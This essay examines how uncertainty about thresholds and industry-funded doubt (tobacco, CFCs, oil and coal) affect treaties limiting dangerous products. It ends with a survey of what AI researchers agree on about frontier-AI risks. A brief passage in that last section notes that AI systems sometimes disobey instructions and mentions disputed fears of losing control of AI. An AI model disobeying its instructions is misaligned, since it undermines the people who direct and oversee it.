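Some kinds of damage grow steadily, while others begin suddenly at a threshold. An ice sheet, for example, can shrink slowly until it passes a point where it will keep collapsing even if the temperature stops rising. Threshold uncertainty means not knowing what level of activity triggers severe harm, and impact uncertainty means not knowing how bad the harm will be beyond that level.

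In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg report an experiment in which groups of students tried to avoid a disaster. The groups usually succeeded when they didn't know how bad the disaster would be, but failed when they didn't know at what point it would begin.

Suppose ten states can each give up to 15 units of restraint, and each state loses 1 point for every unit it gives. If together they give less than a threshold amount, a disaster takes 50 points from each of them. Suppose also that they all know the threshold is 100, and each gives 10. A state that withdraws saves 10 points but causes the disaster and loses 50. Giving even one unit less would also cause the disaster. Each state therefore has a selfish reason to do its share if it trusts the others to do theirs. If it expects them to give nothing, it will give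 nothing either, because its own 15 units cannot reach 100. Game theorists call this a coordination game.

Uncertainty about the disaster's impact changes very little. If each state could lose anything from 20 to 80, the average loss would still be 50, and even the smallest loss would be twice what a state saved by withdrawing.

Now suppose the loss from disaster is again exactly 50, but the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150. To be safe, all ten states would have to give their full 15 units. A state that gives one unit less saves 1 and raises the chance of disaster by one in a hundred, which adds an expected loss of only 0.5. It therefore gains by holding back that unit, and the same is true of each further unit. If it gives nothing while the others give 15 each, it saves 15 and faces a 15% chance of losing 50, an expected loss of 7.5.

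The same calculation applies to every state, whatever the others do, so nobody gives anything, the disaster is certain, and each state loses 50. If they had all given 15 units, each would have lost only those 15. The group does worse because withholding a unit saves one state 1 but adds an expected loss of 0.5 to each of the ten, or 5 in total. The uncertain threshold has turned the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by not cooperating, but all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

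Narrowing the range can restore cooperation. If each state stands to lose 50 and restraint costs 1 per unit, restraint can hold when the range is no more than 50 units wide, for example from 75 to 125. Restraint could also hold with the original range if each state stood to lose more than 100, or if a unit of restraint cost less than 0.5. Cheap substitutes for a dangerous product can therefore make up for a poor estimate of the threshold.

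The number of states sharing the loss also matters. Suppose the ten states merged into two blocs, each losing 250 in a disaster. A bloc that held back one unit would still save 1, but it would add 2.5 to its own expected loss, so both blocs could keep giving. Climate change may partly resemble this case. According to *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, the world may be unable to avoid a climate threshold without cuts by a few large emitters such as China and the United States, so each of them has a reason to act if it is confident that enough others will.

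### The experiments with poker chips

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested whether people stop cooperating when the range of possible tipping points becomes too wide. They reused the results from two versions of their 2012 game and ran three new versions. In all, 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played in groups of ten.

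Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, plus €20 that they couldn't spend, so that nobody would lose their own money. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. The cheap chips stood for ordinary cuts in emissions and the expensive ones for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Each chip bought paid every member of the group €0.05. But if the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each student lost €15.

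The threshold averaged 150 chips in every version, or 15 per student. In one version the students knew the exact number, and in the others they knew only a range. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but could ignore both. After the students bought their chips, a computerised spinning wheel set the threshold.

A student who bought one fewer expensive chip saved €1 but gave up a five-cent payment, for a net gain of €0.95. Dividing the possible loss of €15 by €0.95 gives about 15.8. In theory, groups should therefore be able to cooperate when the range is less than 15.8 chips wide, and should fail when it is wider.

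| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average chips per group | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 (the others had a chance of 30% to 80%) | 153.5 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 117.4 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 112.9 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None (one group had a 7% chance) | 77.2 | 18% |

The students behaved much as the theory predicted. Cooperation fell sharply when the range grew from 10 chips to 20, although a person would hardly notice the difference between "145 to 155" and "140 to 160". Purely selfish players would have stopped giving, but the students still gave some chips, partly because the first ten were so cheap.

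As the range widened, the students also pledged more but contributed less. When the threshold was between 100 and 200, they most often proposed that the group buy 200 chips and pledged to buy 20 themselves, but most often bought only the ten cheap ones. In a questionnaire afterwards, students who had faced the wider ranges said they had made their proposals and pledges mainly to encourage others to contribute. The gap between governments' temperature goals and their climate pledges looks somewhat similar.

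### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lose

In the 1990s, the political scientist Oran Young argued that uncertainty can make a treaty easier to reach. He used the idea of a "veil of uncertainty", which Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan had developed to explain how people agree on a constitution. People who cannot tell how a rule will affect them personally tend to accept one that is fair to everybody. A government that does not know whether it will gain or lose from a treaty may do the same.

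Suppose a river will flood one of three countries, causing 90 in damage, unless each pays 20 for a dam. If nobody knows which country will flood, each faces an expected loss of 30 and is willing to pay 20. Once hydrologists work out which country it will be, the other two have nothing to gain from the dam and refuse to pay, so the agreement collapses because the science improved.

Na and Shin (1998) reached a similar result in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, using a three-country model. Before the uncertainty is resolved, the countries have the same expectations and can form a stable agreement. Afterwards their interests differ, and at least one of them may want to leave. Na and Shin concluded that better scientific information could do more harm than good in such cases.

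That conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. In the river example, the country that will flood could pay the other two countries' shares, spending 60 to avoid a loss of 90, and the other two would have no reason to refuse. In *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2009), such payments reduce the harm from learning and can even make learning beneficial.

Finus and Pintassilgo also distinguish uncertainty about the total benefit of a treaty from uncertainty about who will receive it. If countries are unsure only about the total, learning helps because they can match their efforts to the danger. If they are unsure only about the distribution, learning it before they join can reduce the stable agreement from three members to two. Suitable payments bring it back to at least three, and more if many countries take part in the talks. In *The Effects of Learning on the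 Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, Fujita extended Na and Shin's model to any number of countries and found no significant difference between negotiating before and after learning.

Kolstad found that learning can make a treaty larger or smaller even when all the countries are alike. In his model, each country either cuts its pollution or doesn't, and the size of the treaty depends on how much of the cost of its own cut a country recovers in benefits. If each cut gives every country a benefit worth 30% of the cost of a cut, four countries that all cut each recover 120% of their costs, while three recover only 90%. A treaty of four is therefore stable, because the other three would stop cutting if one left. A fifth member could leave and still benefit from the cuts of the remaining four. If the benefit is only 7%, a treaty needs fifteen members before each one's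 benefits exceed its costs.

Suppose the two percentages are equally likely. If countries learn which is true before joining, they form a treaty of either four or fifteen members, an average of 9.5. If they never learn it, they go by the average of the percentages, and six join. If they learn it after joining but before deciding whether to cut, only a treaty of four is stable. A member of a larger treaty could leave and rely on the others to keep cutting if the benefit turned out to be high.

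Different odds can reverse the effect of learning. If the higher percentage has only a 5% chance, the treaty has thirteen members without learning, and either four or fifteen if countries learn after joining. Finus and Pintassilgo nevertheless group Kolstad's *Systematic uncertainty in self-enforcing international environmental agreements* (2007) with studies whose main conclusion was that learning makes outcomes worse.

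Countries negotiating real treaties can often predict whether they will gain or lose. Oil exporters knew from the start of the climate talks that limits on fossil fuels would hurt them, and low-lying island states knew that they would suffer without those limits. A government that learns only after signing that it is losing from a treaty can withdraw, unless the treaty makes leaving worse than staying.

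History provides some evidence against Young too. The economist Richard Cooper studied treaties on infectious disease and concluded, according to Kolstad, that countries cooperated only once they had resolved most of the uncertainty. European governments began holding conferences on cholera in 1851, while doctors still disagreed about whether it was contagious. They adopted their first lasting convention in 1892, several years after Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes cholera. Other interests also played a part, since Britain resisted quarantine, which was expensive for its shipping.

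Cooper and Young could both be right, because they describe different kinds of uncertainty. The governments at the cholera conferences disagreed about what caused the disease and therefore about what would stop it. In Young's argument, governments know what the hazard is but not which countries it will hurt most. The cholera talks also provide some of the limited evidence on what happens when scientists don't agree about a hazard, although the resulting treaties covered quarantine and sanitary measures rather than limits on a dangerous technology.

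### How far the games resemble real negotiations

Students playing anonymously for a few euros may not behave like ministers. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that all but one of the twelve earlier experiments they reviewed on uncertain thresholds also used students. They also left climate change out of the instructions so that players' opinions about it would not affect their choices. This makes their results easier to compare with other experiments, but they describe the chips as a metaphor and say that applying the theory to real climate policy will take further research.

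Their students also played for real only once, whereas governments meet every year and can see what the others have done. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) therefore used a game with ten rounds. Its 240 participants, from an Australian university, played in groups of six and started with $40 each. In each round, a player could pay $0, $2 or $4 into the group's shared fund. If the fund ended below the threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money.

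When players knew the threshold was $120, groups had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss, on average. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, the chance fell to 42%. Halfway through, some groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range. Those who learned the threshold was between $84 and $156 did no better, with a 38% chance. Those who learned it was between $108 and $132 had a 61% chance. These groups clearly paid more after the warning, but with only ten groups in each version, the difference between 42% and 61% could be due to luck.

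Threshold uncertainty therefore still hurt cooperation in the longer game, but much less than in the single-round one. According to the theory, selfish players facing the widest range would pay about $11 per group, but groups paid $101 on average. Players could watch one another and respond, as governments can to some extent through the reports they exchange. Even so, only two of the ten groups with the narrow warning paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although that was just $22 per player.

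Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that scientists might have to locate a climate threshold to within 10% to 30% before governments would cooperate to avoid it, but they acknowledge that their experiment cannot directly establish the figure. It probably differs for each hazard, because it depends on how much restraint costs and how much each country stands to lose. Barrett doubts that science will solve the problem, and told Climate Central that uncertainty about the climate threshold could never fall to nearly zero.

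Players in these experiments also all knew the same odds, while real negotiators often disagree about them. Suppose that in the game with ten states, five governments are certain that the threshold is 60 and the other five are certain that it is 140. The optimists might give 12 units each, reach 60, and stop. The pessimists could add at most 75, leaving the total below 140, so they would see no point in giving anything. If they are right, the disaster happens. A joint scientific assessment could get the two groups to agree on the odds, but if it concluded that any threshold from 60 to 140 was equally likely, the range would be too wide to sustain any restraint.

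Unlike the players, governments can also write penalties into a treaty. With a threshold between 50 and 150, a state gains at most 7.5 by holding back while the others give their full share. A trade penalty of 8 on any state that gave less than 15 units would outweigh that gain even if the science did not improve. Barrett and Dannenberg, as well as Hurlstone and colleagues, cite the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions as a successful example of such enforcement.

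The ozone treaty is an imperfect test of their argument, though. The negotiators' projections showed damage that grew with emissions and did not depend on a known or suspected threshold. If the EPA was right that the United States would gain from controls even if it acted alone, the country did not face a prisoner's dilemma, and the trade restrictions mattered mainly for getting other countries to join the treaty and stay in it.

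## How industries with a stake delay or speed up limits

Unlike the players in the games about uncertain thresholds, some firms in real negotiations gain from keeping the range wide. If governments limit a product only once they feel sure that it is dangerous, its makers can postpone the limit by making the danger look doubtful. American cigarette companies set out to do this in 1953, and CFC producers and fossil-fuel companies later used similar methods. Yet in 1986, American CFC producers began to support international limits on CFCs.

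### Telling interested opposition from honest dissent

Interested opposition is resistance to limits by firms or states that would lose from them, including efforts to make the science look less settled. It doesn't have to involve falsehoods. For example, a coal company may openly argue, perhaps correctly, that a limit would cost too much.

Scientists who honestly disagree with their colleagues can be hard to tell apart from opponents with a stake in the outcome, because firms often quote these scientists or pay for their work. Nobody knows yet whether the dissenters are wrong, so that can't be used to tell the two groups apart. The US National Academy of Sciences cut the 1979 estimate of ozone loss by more than three quarters within five years, so anyone who had called it unreliable was right, regardless of who paid them.

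It is useful to ask whether dissenters disclose who funds them, whether a firm's public claims match what its own researchers have told it, and whether the firm demands as much proof for claims that help it as for claims that hurt it. Failing these tests gives people a reason to distrust a speaker, but doesn't make the speaker's claim false. Critics of an industry should have to pass them too. Outsiders can rarely compare a firm's public claims with its internal findings until a lawsuit or a leak exposes its files, often decades later. By then, governments have made the decisions that the comparison could have informed.

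### Tobacco and the methods of manufactured doubt

In 1950, separate studies in the United States and Britain linked smoking to lung cancer. In Britain, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 male patients who did not. Nearly all the men in both groups smoked, but only 2 of those with cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. The difference was too large to be due to chance, and the heaviest smokers were at the greatest risk. But most smokers never get lung cancer, so a sceptic could always point to healthy ones.

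The public became alarmed a little later. *Reader's Digest* published "Cancer by the Carton" in December 1952, and the next year doctors in New York reported that mice painted with cigarette tar had developed tumours. In December 1953 the heads of six American tobacco companies met and agreed to fight science with science, according to *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018), which draws on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway.

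Tobacco companies began by funding research that cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. In 1954 they hired a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little, to run a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which looked for such work and paid for it. Some of the science it supported was sound. For example, it backed Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer, because evidence of other causes made smoking seem less responsible for the disease.

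They also publicised real but unrepresentative results. In 1954 the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised studies favouring the industry and questioned the rest.

In January 1954, tobacco companies told newspaper readers across the United States that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. They could repeat this for decades because they never said what would count as proof. In a 1969 memo, an executive at Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, wrote that "doubt is our product", even though companies' own research had by then linked smoking to several health risks.

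Tobacco companies also lobbied governments. In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. A year later Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packs but barred regulators for several years from requiring warnings in advertisements. In 2000 an expert committee reported that tobacco companies had spent years trying to undermine the World Health Organization's work on smoking.

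Governments adopted the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in May 2003, 53 years after the first strong studies linking smoking to lung cancer. Parties must ban tobacco advertising as far as their constitutions allow, and health warnings must cover at least 30% of the main surfaces of a pack. The convention does not cap how many cigarettes anyone may make or sell.

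The industry caused only part of that delay. Many doctors and legislators smoked, and smoking was part of everyday life. Smoking also mostly harms people in the country where it happens, so governments could act without a treaty, and many did long before 2003. The tobacco case is therefore better evidence of the methods an industry uses to delay limits than of how many years those methods can add to a negotiation.

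### How true results can mislead

Because historians can't observe what would have happened in the 1950s without the tobacco campaign, Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model to see whether true but selectively presented results could mislead officials who weigh evidence rationally.

Scientists in the model compare two options, such as an old and a new medical treatment. They know the old one works half the time. The new one works slightly more often, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either slightly higher or slightly lower. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that the new treatment is better, and those who think it probably is test it a fixed number of times each round. They share their results and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Policymakers run no tests. They start out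 sceptical of the new treatment, hear from some of the scientists, and update by the same rule. A propagandist sees every result and sends policymakers only those that make the new treatment look worse.

Suppose the new treatment works 55% of the time, and 20 scientists each test it on ten patients every round. By chance, about 26% of their studies will record fewer than five successes, so the propagandist will have about five misleading results to send to a policymaker each round. A typical study raises the odds that the treatment is better by about a fifth, but a typical misleading one cuts those odds almost in half. If the policymaker also hears from ten of the scientists, their studies multiply the odds by about seven, but the five misleading ones divide them by more than twenty. The policymaker therefore grows more confident in the wrong answer each round, even as the scientists approach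 the right one. To tend to move towards the truth, the policymaker would have to hear from at least 16 of the 20 scientists.

Larger studies give the propagandist fewer misleading results to use. About 13% of studies with 100 patients would mislead, compared with fewer than one in a thousand studies with 1,000 patients. But adding more scientists can make matters worse, because the propagandist has more misleading results to choose from, while policymakers who have time to listen to only a few scientists hear no more honest evidence than before.

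Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist run studies and hide the unwelcome ones. The propagandist did best by making each study as small as possible. With enough money to test 1,000 patients, a propagandist could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the 450 or so failures. But sharing other people's results was often more effective, as well as cheaper and harder to detect. Even a journalist with no stake could slow policymakers down by always reporting one result from each side.

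The policymakers in this model naively trust the propagandist as much as any scientist and never wonder why all the propagandist's results point the same way. They also often count the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When the researchers removed this double counting, the propagandist had less influence, but the overall pattern was similar. The policymakers have no voters, donors or budgets to worry about, so the model shows that selective sharing could delay action even by officials who want only the truth. Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model cannot prove selective sharing delayed action on tobacco, but they think the historical record makes it likely.

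An assessment body may help by showing governments all the evidence at once. For example, the joint ozone assessment of 1985 left opponents of controls with fewer differences between assessments to exploit.

### Why DuPont changed sides

In 1972, before anyone had claimed that CFCs harmed the ozone layer, DuPont invited other producers to investigate what happened to the gases after their release. Nineteen companies eventually paid for at least $20 million of research at universities and government laboratories, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

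After Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis in 1974, producers also attacked the science. They bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning it, and an aerosol industry trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents. Andersen and colleagues write that industry worked behind the scenes to discourage federal funding for research likely to implicate CFCs. Unlike the tobacco companies, though, DuPont said what would change its position. In advertisements in 1975, it promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone.

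Companies that used CFCs had different interests from those that made them. SC Johnson, which made household sprays, dropped CFCs in 1975 and advertised the change, and Gillette soon offered alternatives too. These companies could switch to other propellants, some of them cheaper, while CFC producers would lose sales.

In September 1986 an alliance of American CFC producers and users announced that it would support an international limit on the growth of production. DuPont took a similar position days later. When three senators reminded the company of its 1975 promise to stop making CFCs if they were shown to endanger health, its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied in early March 1988 that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out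 CFCs.

Pielke thinks DuPont saw a business opportunity in substitutes for CFCs. He reports that the company applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the Montreal Protocol, and that in 1988 the head of its CFC division spoke of "a billion-pound market", measured by weight. In 1987 an EPA team of experts from five countries estimated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. Few customers would pay that much more while CFCs were legal, so DuPont needed a limit to sell the substitutes. But a household refrigerator uses only a few hundred grams of refrigerant, so its buyer would hardly notice the added cost.

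Substitutes for CFCs probably made limits tolerable for DuPont, but they don't explain very well when the company accepted them. DuPont had known of the leading substitute since 1976, yet it opposed regulation for another decade and cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked less likely.

The basic patents on CFCs had expired well before the ozone theory was published in 1974. Chemists at General Motors had identified CFCs as refrigerants in 1928, and American patents then lasted 17 years. This contradicts the claim by some sceptics that the producers invented the ozone problem because their patents were expiring. The producers had also spent years attacking the theory. New patents may still have given DuPont an advantage over smaller firms that couldn't afford the research.

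The desire to bind European rivals explains more about the alliance's position in 1986. American firms had lost most of their aerosol market in 1978, while most European firms kept theirs. An environmental group's lawsuit had since forced the EPA to decide by late 1987 whether to regulate CFCs further. If limits were coming anyway, American producers would prefer limits that also applied to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and to producers in France and Germany. This fits the alliance's request for an international limit instead of a national one. Rivalry with European firms doesn't explain why DuPont then went beyond the treaty by promising to stop production.

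DuPont may also have feared liability for skin cancer. This explanation has the least support, because a court would have struggled to trace one person's cancer to one company's gas. Breaking its promise to the public was probably a more immediate risk for the company.

The new scientific evidence best explains DuPont's reversal in March 1988. Substitutes, patents and rivals had hardly changed in those nine days, and one of DuPont's own researchers had worked on the panel that produced the evidence. But ICI received the same report and, according to Andersen and colleagues, remained sceptical and obstructive even after governments signed the Protocol. Evidence alone therefore did not determine a producer's position. DuPont had already invested in alternatives and made a public promise, and the treaty required it to halve production anyway.

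### The Global Climate Coalition

American industry soon organised against climate limits. In June 1989 the National Association of Manufacturers started the Global Climate Coalition, which grew from 16 member organisations to 79 within two years. The coalition was partly a reaction to the Montreal Protocol, according to *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022), because its founders wanted to prevent mandatory cuts in carbon emissions before governments could agree on them. Power companies and the coal, steel and rail industries made up about 45% of the membership. Oil and gas organisations were only 15%, but one of them, the American Petroleum Institute, represented all the major oil companies.

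The coalition argued mainly that the science was uncertain, that cuts would be expensive, and that developing countries had to take part. It commissioned economic studies, testified before Congress and sent representatives to the climate talks. In 1992, the day before the IPCC presented new findings, it held a press conference where two well-known sceptics said there was essentially no evidence of global warming.

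The coalition held climate models to a stricter standard of proof than its own claims. It called the models too uncertain to justify action, yet its first commissioned study forecast that cutting emissions by 20% would raise electricity costs by 20% for industry and 15% for households. At the Rio conference, it distributed a video claiming that more carbon dioxide would help feed the hungry.

The Global Climate Coalition's public statements only partly matched what its advisers told it. In December 1995, Lenny Bernstein of Mobil drafted a guide to climate science for the coalition, according to Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer*. He wrote that the basis of the greenhouse effect and the potential impact of human emissions "cannot be denied", and rejected the main sceptical theories as unconvincing. Before releasing the guide, members deleted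 the five pages on those theories and the language acknowledging what scientists agreed on. That same month, the coalition cited two of the sceptics in its bulletin. But Bernstein's draft also argued that the IPCC had gone too far in 1995 when it wrote of a "discernible" human influence, so the coalition's public doubts about that statement were consistent with its advisers' view.

In 1996 the coalition accused the IPCC of improperly removing doubts from that report. *Broad Consensus or “Scientific Cleansing”?* (Edwards and Schneider, 1997) defends the editing and calls the accusation an organised attack meant to discredit the panel's conclusions. Schneider was himself a climate scientist who contributed to the panel's work. To its credit, the coalition gave Congress lists of its members.

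Extracts from other industry documents, published by the US Senate Budget Committee, show that companies used arguments about costs and politics as well as scientific doubt from the start. In 1989 an internal Exxon strategy memo recommended putting more emphasis on costs and political realities. In 1991 a group of coal and electricity companies planned to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)".

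### What Exxon's scientists projected

Exxon's climate research makes it possible to compare a company's public claims with its internal findings in unusual detail. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) covers 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's researchers. Twelve of these, dated 1977 to 2003, contained 16 projections of global temperature. Company scientists built or ran the models for 12 of the projections, mostly with academic colleagues, and took the other four from published work.

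The researchers counted a projection as accurate if it differed from the measured warming by no more than the statistical uncertainty. Of the 16 projections, 10 (63%) were accurate. Some documents contained several projections for different levels of emissions, and if those are grouped, 10 of 12 sets (83%) were accurate. Projections with wide error bars passed more easily, so these percentages partly reflect how cautious the projections were.

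| | Exxon's reported projections | Academic and government projections |
|---|---|---|
| Average projected warming per decade | 0.20°C (±0.04°C) | 0.19°C (±0.03°C) |
| Average skill score | 67% | 69% |
| Uncertainty of the average | ±21% | ±16% |

A skill score of 100% means a perfect match with later temperatures, and a score of zero means a projection was no better than assuming no warming. In documents from 1979 to 1985, Exxon's scientists also estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC reported a discernible human influence on the climate in 1995.

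The company's leaders sounded far less certain. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or more often, sheer speculation" (Fortune, 2023). In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent". According to Supran and colleagues, company scientists had never suggested that human-caused warming would not happen.

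ExxonMobil replied that people who talk about what "Exxon knew" are wrong, and that its understanding had developed along with that of other scientists. According to Scientific American, the company said its research had led to nearly 150 papers, more than 50 of them peer-reviewed. Its spokesman said critics had recast well-intended internal policy debates as a disinformation campaign. Michigan Public (2023) noted that the company issued its statement before the study came out and did not address the study's specifics.

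The company has a point about secrecy. Exxon could not have delayed a treaty by hiding global warming, because five of the 12 documents were published papers and governments had been able to read much the same science in the Charney report since 1979. But if its scientists kept pace with their field, its chief executives had less reason to dismiss the field's models as speculation. A mismatch between public and internal claims does not prove that Raymond was lying, since he may have sincerely disagreed with his own researchers.

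*Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* mentions that Exxon won a 2019 New York case that accused it of misleading people over climate change. The case concerned what Exxon had told investors about the cost of future climate rules, so the verdict didn't settle whether its public statements on the science were honest.

Supran and his co-authors have interests too. Supran and Oreskes have advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in them. Their paper's grant note lists the Rockefeller Family Fund, which has publicly criticised ExxonMobil. But the authors disclosed these roles in the paper, and anyone can compare ExxonMobil's graphs with the temperature record.

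### When a producer changes sides

DuPont's reversal suggests that a producer is more likely to accept limits if it can sell a replacement and the threatened product is a small part of its business. It also suggests that the producer must expect some limit anyway and believe that its competitors will have to obey it.

| | DuPont, 1986–1988 | Cigarette makers, 1950s–1990s | Oil and coal companies, 1990s |
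|---|---|---|---|
| Had a replacement to sell | Yes, at a higher price | No | Some oil companies had natural gas |
| Share of business at risk | CFCs were about 2% of sales | Most of it | Most of it |
| Expected limits anyway | Yes, from the EPA or a treaty | Increasingly, country by country | Not in the United States, where the Senate was hostile |
| Expected rivals to face the same limits | Largely, because of the treaty's trade rules | Within each country | No, since Kyoto set no limits for developing countries |

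Competition can affect whether a company supports limits even when it has no replacement product to sell. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported a 2009 law that gave the US government power to regulate tobacco. Its smaller competitors opposed the law, complaining that restrictions on advertising would protect Philip Morris's lead in the market.

Producers can also change their position on the science without accepting strict limits. BP left the Global Climate Coalition in 1997, Shell in 1998 and Ford in 1999, but BP and Shell kept selling oil. CFC users moved faster once they had alternatives. Before regulators had approved DuPont's leading substitute, car makers announced they would adopt it, which gave chemical companies the confidence to build plants. Andersen and colleagues think such firms were vital to the phase-out, though Andersen worked with many of them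 at the EPA and may be inclined to praise them.

All these conditions come from cases whose outcomes are known. They could help predict which firms will resist a future limit, but one clear reversal cannot show which condition matters most.

### Could cost alone explain the delay?

Industry campaigns against climate science may have made little difference. The US Senate and Saudi Arabia would have had economic reasons to resist climate limits even if nobody had funded sceptics. CFC producers also attacked the science, but governments limited CFCs anyway because the limits were affordable. Pielke suggests in *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, an earlier version of his essay published by Dialogue Earth, that climate policy might have gone better if governments had concentrated on technology first instead of arguing over science.

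It is hard to prove that the campaigns delayed limits. Brulle told Grist that the Global Climate Coalition had "achieved enormous success", on a budget that Grist puts at $500,000 to $2 million a year. His article documents the coalition's activities far more thoroughly than their effects. A large industry might spend that little on a campaign even if it thought success was unlikely.

However, governments act on what they believe a limit will cost, and the same industries tried to influence those beliefs. Refrigeration companies had predicted that losing CFCs would have dire economic consequences, but by 2017 about 85% of the former uses of ozone-depleting chemicals had moved to options outside that family of chemicals or had stopped. From its first year, the Global Climate Coalition promoted high estimates of the cost of cutting emissions. Some of the apparent effect of cost may therefore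 be due to lobbying.

The Global Climate Coalition, an industry group, probably influenced President Bush's decision to reject the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, but he might have rejected it anyway. His objections matched the group's three main arguments. According to State Department notes prepared for a meeting with the group that June, he rejected the treaty partly because of the coalition's advice. Nobody has reliably estimated how many years such campaigns delayed limits on emissions.

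## What AI researchers agree on about the dangers

Cigarette and oil companies cast doubt on dangers that most of the relevant scientists already accepted. AI researchers agree that widely on some dangers of frontier AI but not on others. Few dispute that criminals use AI in cyberattacks, or that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions. They disagree about whether people could lose control of AI altogether, and their estimates of the chance that it will wipe out humanity range from almost zero to 50% or more.

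The evidence about AI researchers' views on the dangers comes from expert panels, surveys and open letters, and all three can mislead. Panels tend to publish what all their members can accept, surveys miss the people who don't reply, and only people who agree with a letter sign it.

### How two expert panels chose their findings

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI, leads both of the main international assessments. In February 2026 he and a large group of experts, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and organisations, published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report summarises existing research and endorses no policy. According to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any other contributor or any government that supported the work.

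The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and include citizens of the United States, China and Russia. Bengio's co-chair, Maria Ressa, is a journalist, and some other members study ethics or society, so the panel does not speak for AI researchers alone. It published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* in July 2026.

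The panel had full discretion over what to include, and chose to cover only the most pressing risks and opportunities. The report represents a "broad consensus" among the members, but no member has to endorse every point, and readers can't tell from this disclaimer which members doubted which statements. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but they did not do so for this report, so they had less chance to soften it.

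A text that 40 people can broadly accept is often milder than the views of the most worried among them. According to Mila, the AI institute Bengio founded in Quebec, the co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for governments. Bengio uses stronger language when he speaks for himself, as in the November 2026 CBS News piece *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He led both assessments, so they are not fully independent of each other.

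### Misuse in cyberattacks and biology

Both assessments conclude that attackers already use AI. The United Nations report mentions documented cases of criminals using it in cyberattacks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers do so. Researchers also know what causes the danger, which is that AI systems can find weaknesses in software and write code that exploits them. They don't know how large the danger will become, partly because defenders can use the same systems to find and repair the weaknesses first.

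The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. AI systems now match or beat experts on some tests relevant to making such weapons, including tests of troubleshooting virology experiments. But making a virus also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and researchers disagree about how far good advice can make up for a lack of them. The UN panel writes only that AI *may* allow novices to misuse biotechnology.

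AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked them how concerned they were about various scenarios for the next thirty years. About 70% had substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Researchers can be very concerned about something they think is unlikely, so this figure does not show how likely they consider the scenario.

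Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI disaster depend heavily on how the question defines it. More than 270 experts surveyed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave a 10% chance, in the next five years, of a catastrophe that kills over a million people or costs more than $100 billion if nobody adds more safeguards, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harmful event by the end of 2050, with fifty deaths enough to qualify. These estimates are closer than they look, because a steady 10% chance every five years adds up to about 40% by 2050, and smaller disasters are more likely than larger ones. Both estimates include harms other than deliberate misuse.

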